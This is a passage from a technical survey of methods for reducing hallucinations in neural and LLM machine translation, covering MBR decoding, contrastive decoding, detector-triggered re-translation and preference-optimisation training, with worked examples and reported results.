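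Greedy search picks the likeliest word each time and writes "the train is late". A beam of two keeps both "the" and "breakfast" after the first step. At the third step it keeps "the train is" (0.42) and "breakfast was very" (0.3) and drops "the train runs" (0.28). It then outputs the breakfast sentence, which has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.252 for "the train is late". A wider beam can produce more hallucinations in this way, as Wang and Sennrich found on unfamiliar text.

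Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability. In this example, the model would write about a train 70% of the time and about breakfast 30% of the time.

Real translation models spread their probability thinly over many possible translations. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On text unlike the training data, in Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%, and the samples included the beam search output for fewer than one sentence in ten. They conclude that the most probable translation is essentially arbitrary.

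However, single random samples scored worse than beam search on German–English news, averaging 23.6 on METEOR, a word-overlap score, compared with 37.1.

### Choosing the translation most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws many samples and outputs the one that is most similar to the rest. Unlike minimum risk training, it leaves the model unchanged. For samples s₁ to s_n, it chooses

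$$y^*=\underset{s_i}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(s_i,s_j)$$

The utility u is a similarity score such as chrF, so each sample serves in turn as a reference translation for the others. Suppose the four train translations are the samples, and u is the share of words that two of them have in common:

| | is late | is delayed | runs late | breakfast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train is late | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.625 |
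| the train is delayed | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.563 |
| the train runs late | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.563 |
| breakfast was very good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

The breakfast sentence was the most probable of the four but now ranks last. The correct translations raise one another's scores even though no two are identical.

A hallucination can still be chosen if the model writes it often enough, because identical copies also raise one another's scores. With many samples from this model, "the train is late" would average about 0.59 and the breakfast sentence 0.30. The breakfast sentence would be chosen if its probability rose above about 46%.

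Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested MBR decoding with 100 samples per sentence and chrF as the utility. On the German–English collections where a system trained on medical text had often hallucinated, MBR decoding scored higher than beam search with a beam of five in two of the four unfamiliar domains. It also produced fewer hallucinations, which they counted as outputs with almost no chrF overlap with the reference, though this count can include other very bad translations. On text like the training data, MBR decoding approached beam search as the number of samples grew but did not beat it.

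MBR decoding was also much less sensitive than beam search to untranslated copies in the training data. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies of the source, around half of the beam search outputs were copies too, but fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs were. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher for Arabic–German. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that this is an artificial test, since developers can easily filter out such copies.

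MBR decoding is less suited to preventing substituted words. Müller and Sennrich found that it still overuses common words and underuses rare ones, though less than beam search does. If most samples have "Norway" and only a few have "Tunisia", the sentences with "Norway" resemble each other more, so MBR tends to choose one of them.

The utility can also introduce wrong words. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to compare samples. In one case, a musician leaves a band in 1970 in the German source but in 1980 in the chosen translation. Most samples in such cases had the right number, but COMET was not sensitive enough to the difference. Genuine errors affected 4.6% of numbers with a version of chrF as the utility, 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another. Beam search reproduced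 numbers and people's names more accurately than MBR decoding with either kind of utility.

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, pooled samples from four versions of the same model because they expected the versions to tend to make different mistakes. With Gemma-2B, a small LLM fine-tuned for translation, this raised average LaBSE similarity between source and translation from 83.5 to at most 84.2 for English–German, and from 77.1 to at most 77.8 for Turkish–English. They treat LaBSE as a measure of hallucination, but a small rise in the average could just as well come from slightly better translations throughout.

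They also found that low average similarity among the samples is a useful sign that the system should give no translation. This resembles the detection method based on Monte Carlo dropout.

### Penalising words that need no source

Contrastive decoding addresses detachment more directly. It computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the real source x and once with something else in its place, such as a random other sentence x′, and lowers the score of words that are likely either way:

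$$\text{score}(y_t)=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use a variant that subtracts the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\text{score}(y_t)=\log\big(p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')\big)$$

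Consider the medical system that turned "Chinese production" into a "Chinese hamster ovary cell". Suppose it has just written "Chinese", λ is 0.7, and the probabilities are as follows:

| Next word | With the real source | With a random source | Difference of logs | Log of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hamster | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.34 | −2.53 |
| production | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.18 | −1.01 |
| violin | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2.76 | −6.91 |

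Ordinary greedy search would choose "hamster". Both contrastive scores rank "production" above "hamster", because "hamster" is likely in medical English whatever the source. But the first score ranks "violin" highest, because a random source makes this absurd word even less likely. Systems that use the first score therefore need a cut-off. Allowing only words with at least 15% of the top word's probability (0.075 here) removes "violin".

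Sennrich and colleagues tested their variant on the smallest M2M-100 model and on SMaLL100, in 57 mostly low-resource translation directions. They chose λ = 0.7 using a single direction, Pashto to Asturian, and left that direction out of the results. They also tried penalising output in the wrong language by adding a second contrast, in which the source stays the same but the model is instructed to write in English or in the source language.

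| | Beam search | Source contrast | Source and language contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M2M-100** | | | |
| Outputs with chrF below 10 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Repetitive outputs | 9.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Average chrF, all directions | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Average chrF, high-resource | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| **SMaLL100** | | | |
| Outputs with chrF below 10 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Repetitive outputs | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
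| Average chrF, all directions | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Average chrF, high-resource | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.0 |

The first row for each model is only a rough count of hallucinations, because it also includes output in the wrong language. The fall in repetitive outputs, which the researchers identified with the four-word repetition rule, is clearer evidence. In the four high-resource directions (English to and from German and French), there were almost no such failures to remove, and the penalty made the translations slightly worse.

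The choice of random sentence hardly mattered. Three runs with different sentences gave nearly identical average scores, and using three sentences at once added only 0.1 chrF points. With source contrast alone, M2M-100 produced English by mistake more often, in 375 of 57,684 outputs, up from 260. Adding the language contrast reduced this to 88.

### Weakening the link to the source

Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, keep the real source for both predictions. For the second, they cut the decoder's cross-attention to 1% of its normal strength, so the model relies almost entirely on the words already written. They use the difference of logs with the 15% cut-off.

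They tested M2M-100 models with 418 million and 1.2 billion parameters in 21 translation directions. They counted hallucinations with ALTI+ and the repetition rule, much as *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* did. English to Pashto had so many hallucinations that the table lists it separately. The last column shows results for a version that reduces the penalty when the model is confident.

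| | Beam search | Fixed penalty | Penalty reduced when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million, English to Pashto | 1,465 | 1,111 | 1,238 |
| 418 million, other 20 directions | 1,403 | 318 | 724 |
| 1.2 billion, English to Pashto | 1,109 | 508 | 800 |
| 1.2 billion, other 20 directions | 943 | 331 | 683 |

These counts may make the method look better than it is, because the method favours words that depend on the source, and ALTI+ measures that same dependence. But the average COMET score, excluding Pashto, also rose from 47.4 to 62.0 for sentences that the smaller model had hallucinated.

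On all the other sentences, the fixed penalty lowered COMET from 77.4 to 74.3. This is a large drop, given that most translations were not hallucinations to begin with. The adjustable penalty has a weight of 1 − p^0.2, where p is the probability of the most likely word, so the weight is about 0.01 at p = 0.95 and about 0.28 at p = 0.2. It kept COMET at 77.0 but left more than twice as many hallucinations in the 20 directions as the fixed penalty did. Waldendorf and colleagues suggest using contrastive decoding only on sentences that a detector has flagged.

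They also ran Sennrich and colleagues' code on the smaller model. It raised the score of hallucinated sentences by a similar amount, from 50.0 to 63.8, without lowering the score of the others. The two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but a random source looks like the safer choice for a system that applies the penalty to every sentence.

The result depends on which second prediction is subtracted. When Waldendorf and colleagues used the smaller M2M model for the second prediction, with its normal access to the source, the larger model's COMET score on hallucinated sentences barely changed (54.4 to 54.2). Cutting the decoder off from the source raised the score to 64.9. This supports their explanation that the second prediction has to simulate detachment from the source.

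### Tests on large language models

Most tests of contrastive decoding in LLM translation have examined failures to translate rather than invented content. Sennrich and colleagues applied only the language contrast to Llama 2, which often answered in English when asked for German. Increasing the penalty weight generally made this rarer, but translation quality fell when the weight exceeded 0.7.

Sia, DeLucia and Duh (2023), in *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation*, penalise the words a model would write if it simply continued the source text. The penalty shrinks by 70% with each new token. It greatly improved translations by XGLM, an older multilingual model. The 7.5-billion-parameter version rose from 3.7 to 27.0 BLEU when translating from English to Portuguese with beam search. Nearly all the gain came from sentences that the models had left in English or not answered.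 Where a model had already produced a translation, the penalty improved about as many sentences as it harmed. Sia and colleagues also warn that it could discourage models from copying names.

They included a method closer to source contrast, which penalises words that are likely from the instruction alone, without the source sentence. It lowered the BLEU score of the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in all three directions from English, with both greedy and beam search. They did not count hallucinations, and detached output would be rare in these languages anyway, so the result mainly shows that the penalty can harm translation when there is little detached output to prevent.

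*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), which studies models that describe images, concludes that the gains reported for contrastive decoding on standard tests came from a change in decoding behaviour and are not evidence of fewer hallucinations. It recommends comparing such methods with greedy decoding and with controls that contain no meaningful contrast. The failed test with the smaller M2M model is a partial control of this kind for translation, but similar controls for current LLMs would be useful.

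MBR decoding is easier to apply to LLMs because it needs only finished translations, which commercial services provide. Daheim and colleagues pooled ten translations from each of three LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On German–English talks, choosing from the pool scored 29.1 BLEU, compared with an average of 24.6 when choosing from one model's translations. They did not report how the pool compared with the best single model, or whether it reduced hallucinations.

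### The cost in computation

MBR decoding with n samples requires n full translations and about n² comparisons. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, which takes 900 comparisons, and Müller and Sennrich used 100, which takes 10,000. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used 256, which takes 65,536 comparisons per sentence. With a neural utility such as COMET, processing each sentence once and reusing the result in every comparison saves time, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. Pooling samples from four models multiplies the number of comparisons by 4 if each model's samples are compared only with each other, or by 16 if all the samples are compared.

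Contrastive decoding takes less computation, but it still roughly doubles the decoder's work because each token needs a second prediction. Adding two language contrasts brings the total to four predictions per token. Sia and colleagues' method needs only one extra prediction per sentence because it reuses the same penalty throughout. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), a study of reasoning in LLMs, saves computation by applying the contrast only at tokens where the model is uncertain.

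### Words the model never learned

None of these rules adds knowledge to the model, so a contrast can promote the correct word only if that word is already reasonably probable. One repaired translation from Waldendorf and colleagues followed the source again and correctly rendered "along the body", but it also contained the meaningless phrase "ability to plague". In weak directions such as English to Pashto, most repaired translations remained poor, and the model's ordinary quality in a language limited the improvement.

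The same limit applies to substituted words. Suppose the source names Tunisia, but a model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.6 and "Tunisia" 0.06. If both words are equally unlikely given a random source, they receive the same penalty and "Norway" still scores higher. The 15% cut-off would exclude "Tunisia" altogether. "Norway" does depend on the source, because the model has detected that the sentence names a country, so a method that rewards such dependence would not reject it.

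## Re-translating flagged sentences and training on the corrections

Instead of changing how the model writes every sentence, a system can make a second attempt only at the translations that a detector finds suspicious:

1. Translate the sentence in the ordinary way.
2. Score the translation with a cheap detector, and output it if the score is good enough.
3. Otherwise, generate several alternative translations.
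4. Score the alternatives with a second method, the ranker.
5. Output the alternative with the best score.

Guerreiro and colleagues' version, DeHallucinator, flags translations with low Seq-Logprob, the model's average confidence. The same model then generates ten alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout, and COMET-QE, a quality estimation network, picks one. The researchers set the threshold to flag roughly the 0.4% of translations with the lowest confidence, which adds about four translations per 100 sentences, although a reader has to wait much longer for a flagged one.

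They tested the method on 200 flagged translations from their German–English corpus and had people judge the replacements. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. COMET-QE detected hallucinations poorly, but it chose between alternative translations slightly better than Seq-Logprob did.

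Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations result from "bad luck" during generation, since a slightly disturbed copy of the model could usually translate the sentence. They make an exception for fully detached hallucinations, which were the hardest to correct and probably come from near-duplicates in the training data.

A replacement translation can still contain a wrong word. One German source describes mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming, and the model first translated it as a line about friendly staff. The replacement describes phones that can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing", and Guerreiro and colleagues list it as a correct translation.

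### Generating and ranking the alternatives

Dale and colleagues (2022) used the same model to compare several ways of producing alternative translations, including ordinary beam search, random sampling and versions of beam search designed to give varied results. Beam search with Monte Carlo dropout clearly worked best. Quality was still rising at ten alternatives, so a system with more computing power available could benefit from generating more.

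They also had three annotators judge translations of 200 sentences. The model had originally hallucinated on about half of them. Each ranker chose from ten alternative translations.

| Ranker | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None (original translation) | 20% | 53% |
| COMET-QE | 54% | 22% |
| ALTI+ | 49% | 22% |
| LaBSE | 56% | 16% |

LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than ALTI+ or COMET-QE. ALTI+ matched COMET-QE on hallucinations without a second network, which is useful for languages that quality estimation doesn't cover. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.57.

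COMET-QE reached 54% correct here but 85% in the DeHallucinator test. The sentences here were harder, since only 20% of the original translations were correct, compared with 33% in the earlier test. Different annotators and instructions may also have contributed to the gap.

To check whether re-translation damages good translations, Dale and colleagues applied the rankers to 150 sentences that the model had already translated correctly. The average COMET score rose from 0.27 to 0.39 with LaBSE and to 0.35 with COMET-QE, but fell slightly to 0.25 with ALTI+. Some translations may have become worse even where the average rose, but flagging a correct translation by mistake seems to do little harm with a good ranker.

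The pipeline can't correct a hallucination that the detector misses. If a detector caught 90% of hallucinations and the ranker removed 70% of those (roughly LaBSE's result here), 37% of all hallucinations would remain.

### Asking a different model

A system can pass flagged sentences to a different model, called a fallback, instead of retrying with the same one. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* tested this with the M2M models, which hallucinated often in low-resource languages.

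Other M2M models corrected oscillatory hallucinations more often than detached ones, and a larger model was not an effective remedy. All the M2M models were trained on the same sentence pairs, so a bad pair that caused one model to produce an unrelated sentence may have had the same effect on the others. The distilled SMaLL100 was a more useful fallback for detached hallucinations than expected for its size, possibly because its training and design were different. But the largest M2M model was particularly poor at correcting SMaLL100's detached hallucinations, perhaps because SMaLL100 had inherited them from it.

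The researchers then tried two models from outside the M2M family, ChatGPT and a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Both greatly improved the translations of sentences on which M2M models had hallucinated, especially in low-resource languages, where NLLB generally did better than ChatGPT. Oscillation almost disappeared. The evidence that ChatGPT helps with detached hallucinations is a higher average quality score rather than a count of those hallucinations.

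A fallback does not have to be more reliable than the main model, as long as it fails on different sentences. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used the same NLLB model as a fallback for ALMA-7B-R, an LLM built on Llama 2 and trained further for translation. On English news, NLLB hallucinated nearly 14 times as often as ALMA. But according to an automatic detector, it produced acceptable translations for an average of 96.5% of the sentences on which ALMA had hallucinated. The lowest rate was 86.9%, for Chinese. NLLB hallucinated on about 8% of all English–Chinese test sentences, so it did only somewhat worse than usual on those where ALMA had hallucinated.

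### From corrections to training pairs

A system that re-translates has to run a detector on every sentence and keep users waiting when it finds a problem. Tang and colleagues therefore ran the pipeline in advance and trained ALMA on the results. They did this for translation from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese:

1. ALMA translated between 2 million and 10 million English news sentences into each language.
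2. BLASER-QE flagged translations that scored 2.5 or lower on its scale from 1 to 5.
3. ALMA wrote 40 alternatives for each flagged sentence, and LaBSE chose one.
4. If the chosen alternative passed the BLASER-QE test, it became the preferred translation in a training pair. The hallucination became the rejected one.

Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones. Random sampling that excluded very unlikely tokens worked best for generating alternatives, and 99.6% of the chosen translations passed the test. The figure was 67.3% for Monte Carlo dropout, which had been the best method for the older German–English model. The researchers suspect that dropout did worse here because Llama 2 was trained without it.

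Preference optimisation trains a model to make the preferred translation y⁺ more probable than the rejected one y⁻. The variant that Tang and colleagues used, contrastive preference optimisation, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)-\log p(y^{+}\mid x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first term compares the two translations. If the hallucination is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as the correction and β is 0.1, the value inside σ is −1 and the first term is 1.31. If training reverses the ratio, the term falls to 0.31. Tang and colleagues adjusted this term to require a wider margin when the two translations' detector scores are further apart.

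The first term depends only on the ratio, so a model could reduce it by making both translations less probable, as long as the hallucination's probability falls by a larger factor. The freed probability could then go to any other output, however bad. The second term, the ordinary training loss on the correction, prevents this by keeping the correction probable.

The next table shows why both terms matter. It gives the number of hallucinations that BLASER-QE found in about 473,000 translations per language.

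| From English into | Before training | First term only | Second term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

Training on the comparison alone worked well in four languages but ruined nearly a fifth of the Russian translations. Training only on the corrections increased hallucinations in three of the five languages. A model apparently learns much more from a correction when the training data also includes the mistake.

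### Reductions and their cost

On separate test sentences, the average hallucination rate fell 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. Re-translating the original model's flagged output would have lowered the rate to 0.002%. Training only on hallucination pairs lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8. When Tang and colleagues mixed in pairs about general translation quality that ALMA's developers had used earlier, the score recovered to 81.6 and the hallucination rate stayed at 0.005%.

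Hallucinations also became rarer in three languages that had played little part in ALMA's training. The rate fell from 0.256% to 0.007% for Italian, from 0.164% to 0.007% for Spanish and from 0.399% to 0.077% for French, an average reduction of 89%. The model seems to have learned something general about avoiding hallucinations. But these are widely used languages related to English, so the result may not carry over to low-resource languages.

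The researchers translated about 9.5 million sentences into German to find 671 pairs, or about one for every 14,000 sentences. Relaxing the threshold for flagging translations gave them more pairs but worse results, with a hallucination rate of 0.018%. Fine-tuning usually took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

### The detector as teacher and examiner

Tang and colleagues used BLASER-QE both to select the training pairs and to count the remaining hallucinations. A model can improve on such a test by learning to produce translations that the detector scores well, without becoming more faithful to the same degree. The measured reduction in hallucinations fell from 96% at the original threshold to 87% and then 75% as the threshold was made stricter. Stricter thresholds also catch milder errors, which the training pairs did not target, so this decline doesn't prove that the model had merely adapted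 to the detector.

Tang and colleagues also checked the results with the rule that looks for repeated four-word phrases, which they had not used to choose the pairs. By this measure, repetitive output fell from 0.81% to 0.06%. The rule also flagged about six times as many of the original translations as BLASER-QE had, which suggests that BLASER-QE had missed many repetitive outputs. Between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations BLASER-QE found were oscillatory, depending on the language. The evidence is therefore strongest for oscillatory hallucinations. For detached hallucinations, it comes only from BLASER-QE, because they report no human count after training.

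Some of the pairs also teach the model the wrong thing. For the fragment "I love", the rejected German translation is "Ich liebe dich so sehr!" ("I love you so much!"). The preferred translation has the same meaning but adds a heart and two more exclamation marks. In an Icelandic pair, a fashion blogger shares two tips in the source and the rejected translation, but three in the preferred translation.

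Training can remove the repetition from a model's output but leave a wrong word in place. In one English headline, drought plans had been stepped up because of water demand. ALMA's German translation kept repeating a phrase about increased water availability. After training, the model produced a fluent headline in which the plans were a response to rising water availability. That error nearly reverses the meaning of the source, and a reader is less likely to notice it than the loop.

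### Pairs chosen by word alignment

Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, built training pairs without first waiting for a model to hallucinate. They collected three translations of each sentence, from a person, ChatGPT and DeepL (or Google Translate for Icelandic). They used a word aligner to measure each translation's coverage, the share of source words with a match in the translation. In each pair, the translation with the highest coverage was labelled as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. This gave 20,074 pairs from a modest amount of text.

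They trained ALMA-13B with direct preference optimisation, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

The frozen copy supplies p_ref, so the loss rewards a widening of the gap between the two translations relative to where training started.

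Three volunteers compared the old and new models on 100 difficult Chinese–English sentences without knowing which was which. The share of translations without hallucinations rose from 64% to 76%, and full hallucinations fell from 3.7% to none. The share without omissions rose more, from 56% to 80%. This fits the method, because coverage drops when a translation leaves something out but not when it adds something.

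The difficult sentences were those on which the original model had the lowest COMET scores. A different model would tend to do better on these sentences even if it were no better overall, so the test probably exaggerates the gain. The average improvement in GPT-4's coverage scores shrank from 5.0 points on the 100 hardest sentences per direction to 1.2 on the 500 hardest. Over the full test sets, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell.

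### Rewards with blind spots

More recent work tries to correct the automatic scores used in training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that two leading quality estimation networks often gave high scores to fluent translations that kept only part of the source's meaning. Their method, *M²PO*, therefore multiplies the quality score by a faithfulness factor from an LLM, between 0.1 for no match and 1 for a full match. A fluent translation with a quality score of 90 and a factor of 0.3 then scores 27, below a plainer but faithful one at 75.

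They also train on more of the candidate translations. They rank eight translations of each sentence and pair the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, because partial errors tend to fall in the middle of the ranking. With a 9-billion-parameter model, average coverage rose from 96.1 to 97.9, compared with 97.1 for ordinary contrastive preference optimisation. An LLM also measured the coverage, so the evaluator again resembles the model that guided the training.

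The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning, where a model keeps generating new translations and learns from their scores. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve low-resource translation using only untranslated text. Unlike in minimum risk training, there is no human translation to compare the output with, so the reward has to come from quality estimation. They found that such training amplifies the network's blind spots so much that a model may repeat the source.

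One example is a sentence about making gymnastics safe. A Chinese translation added that athletes could concentrate on training without worrying about safety. The scoring network gave it −2.05 on a scale from −25 to 0. A Korean translation, in the wrong language, got −2.36.

Liu and colleagues give any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For the rest, they add a word-alignment score of up to 20 points:

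$$r=\text{quality}+20\cdot\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the translation's words that have a match in the source, and R is the share of the source's words that have a match in the translation. If a ten-word source has a fifteen-word translation and ten words match on each side, P is 0.67, R is 1 and the alignment score is 16. The five extra words lower the score by 4 points, much more than the quality network is likely to add for fluent padding. Models trained this way translated better across 1,414 language directions, although the main results are quality scores, not counts of hallucinations.

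Word alignment is still a weak defence against substituted words, but human corrections could supply training pairs for these errors. *StalePO* (2026) uses old post-edits, which are machine translations that people have corrected, to train token-level preferences. For example, if a translator corrected "Norway" to "Tunisia", the two versions form a training pair for an error that an automatic detector could easily have missed.
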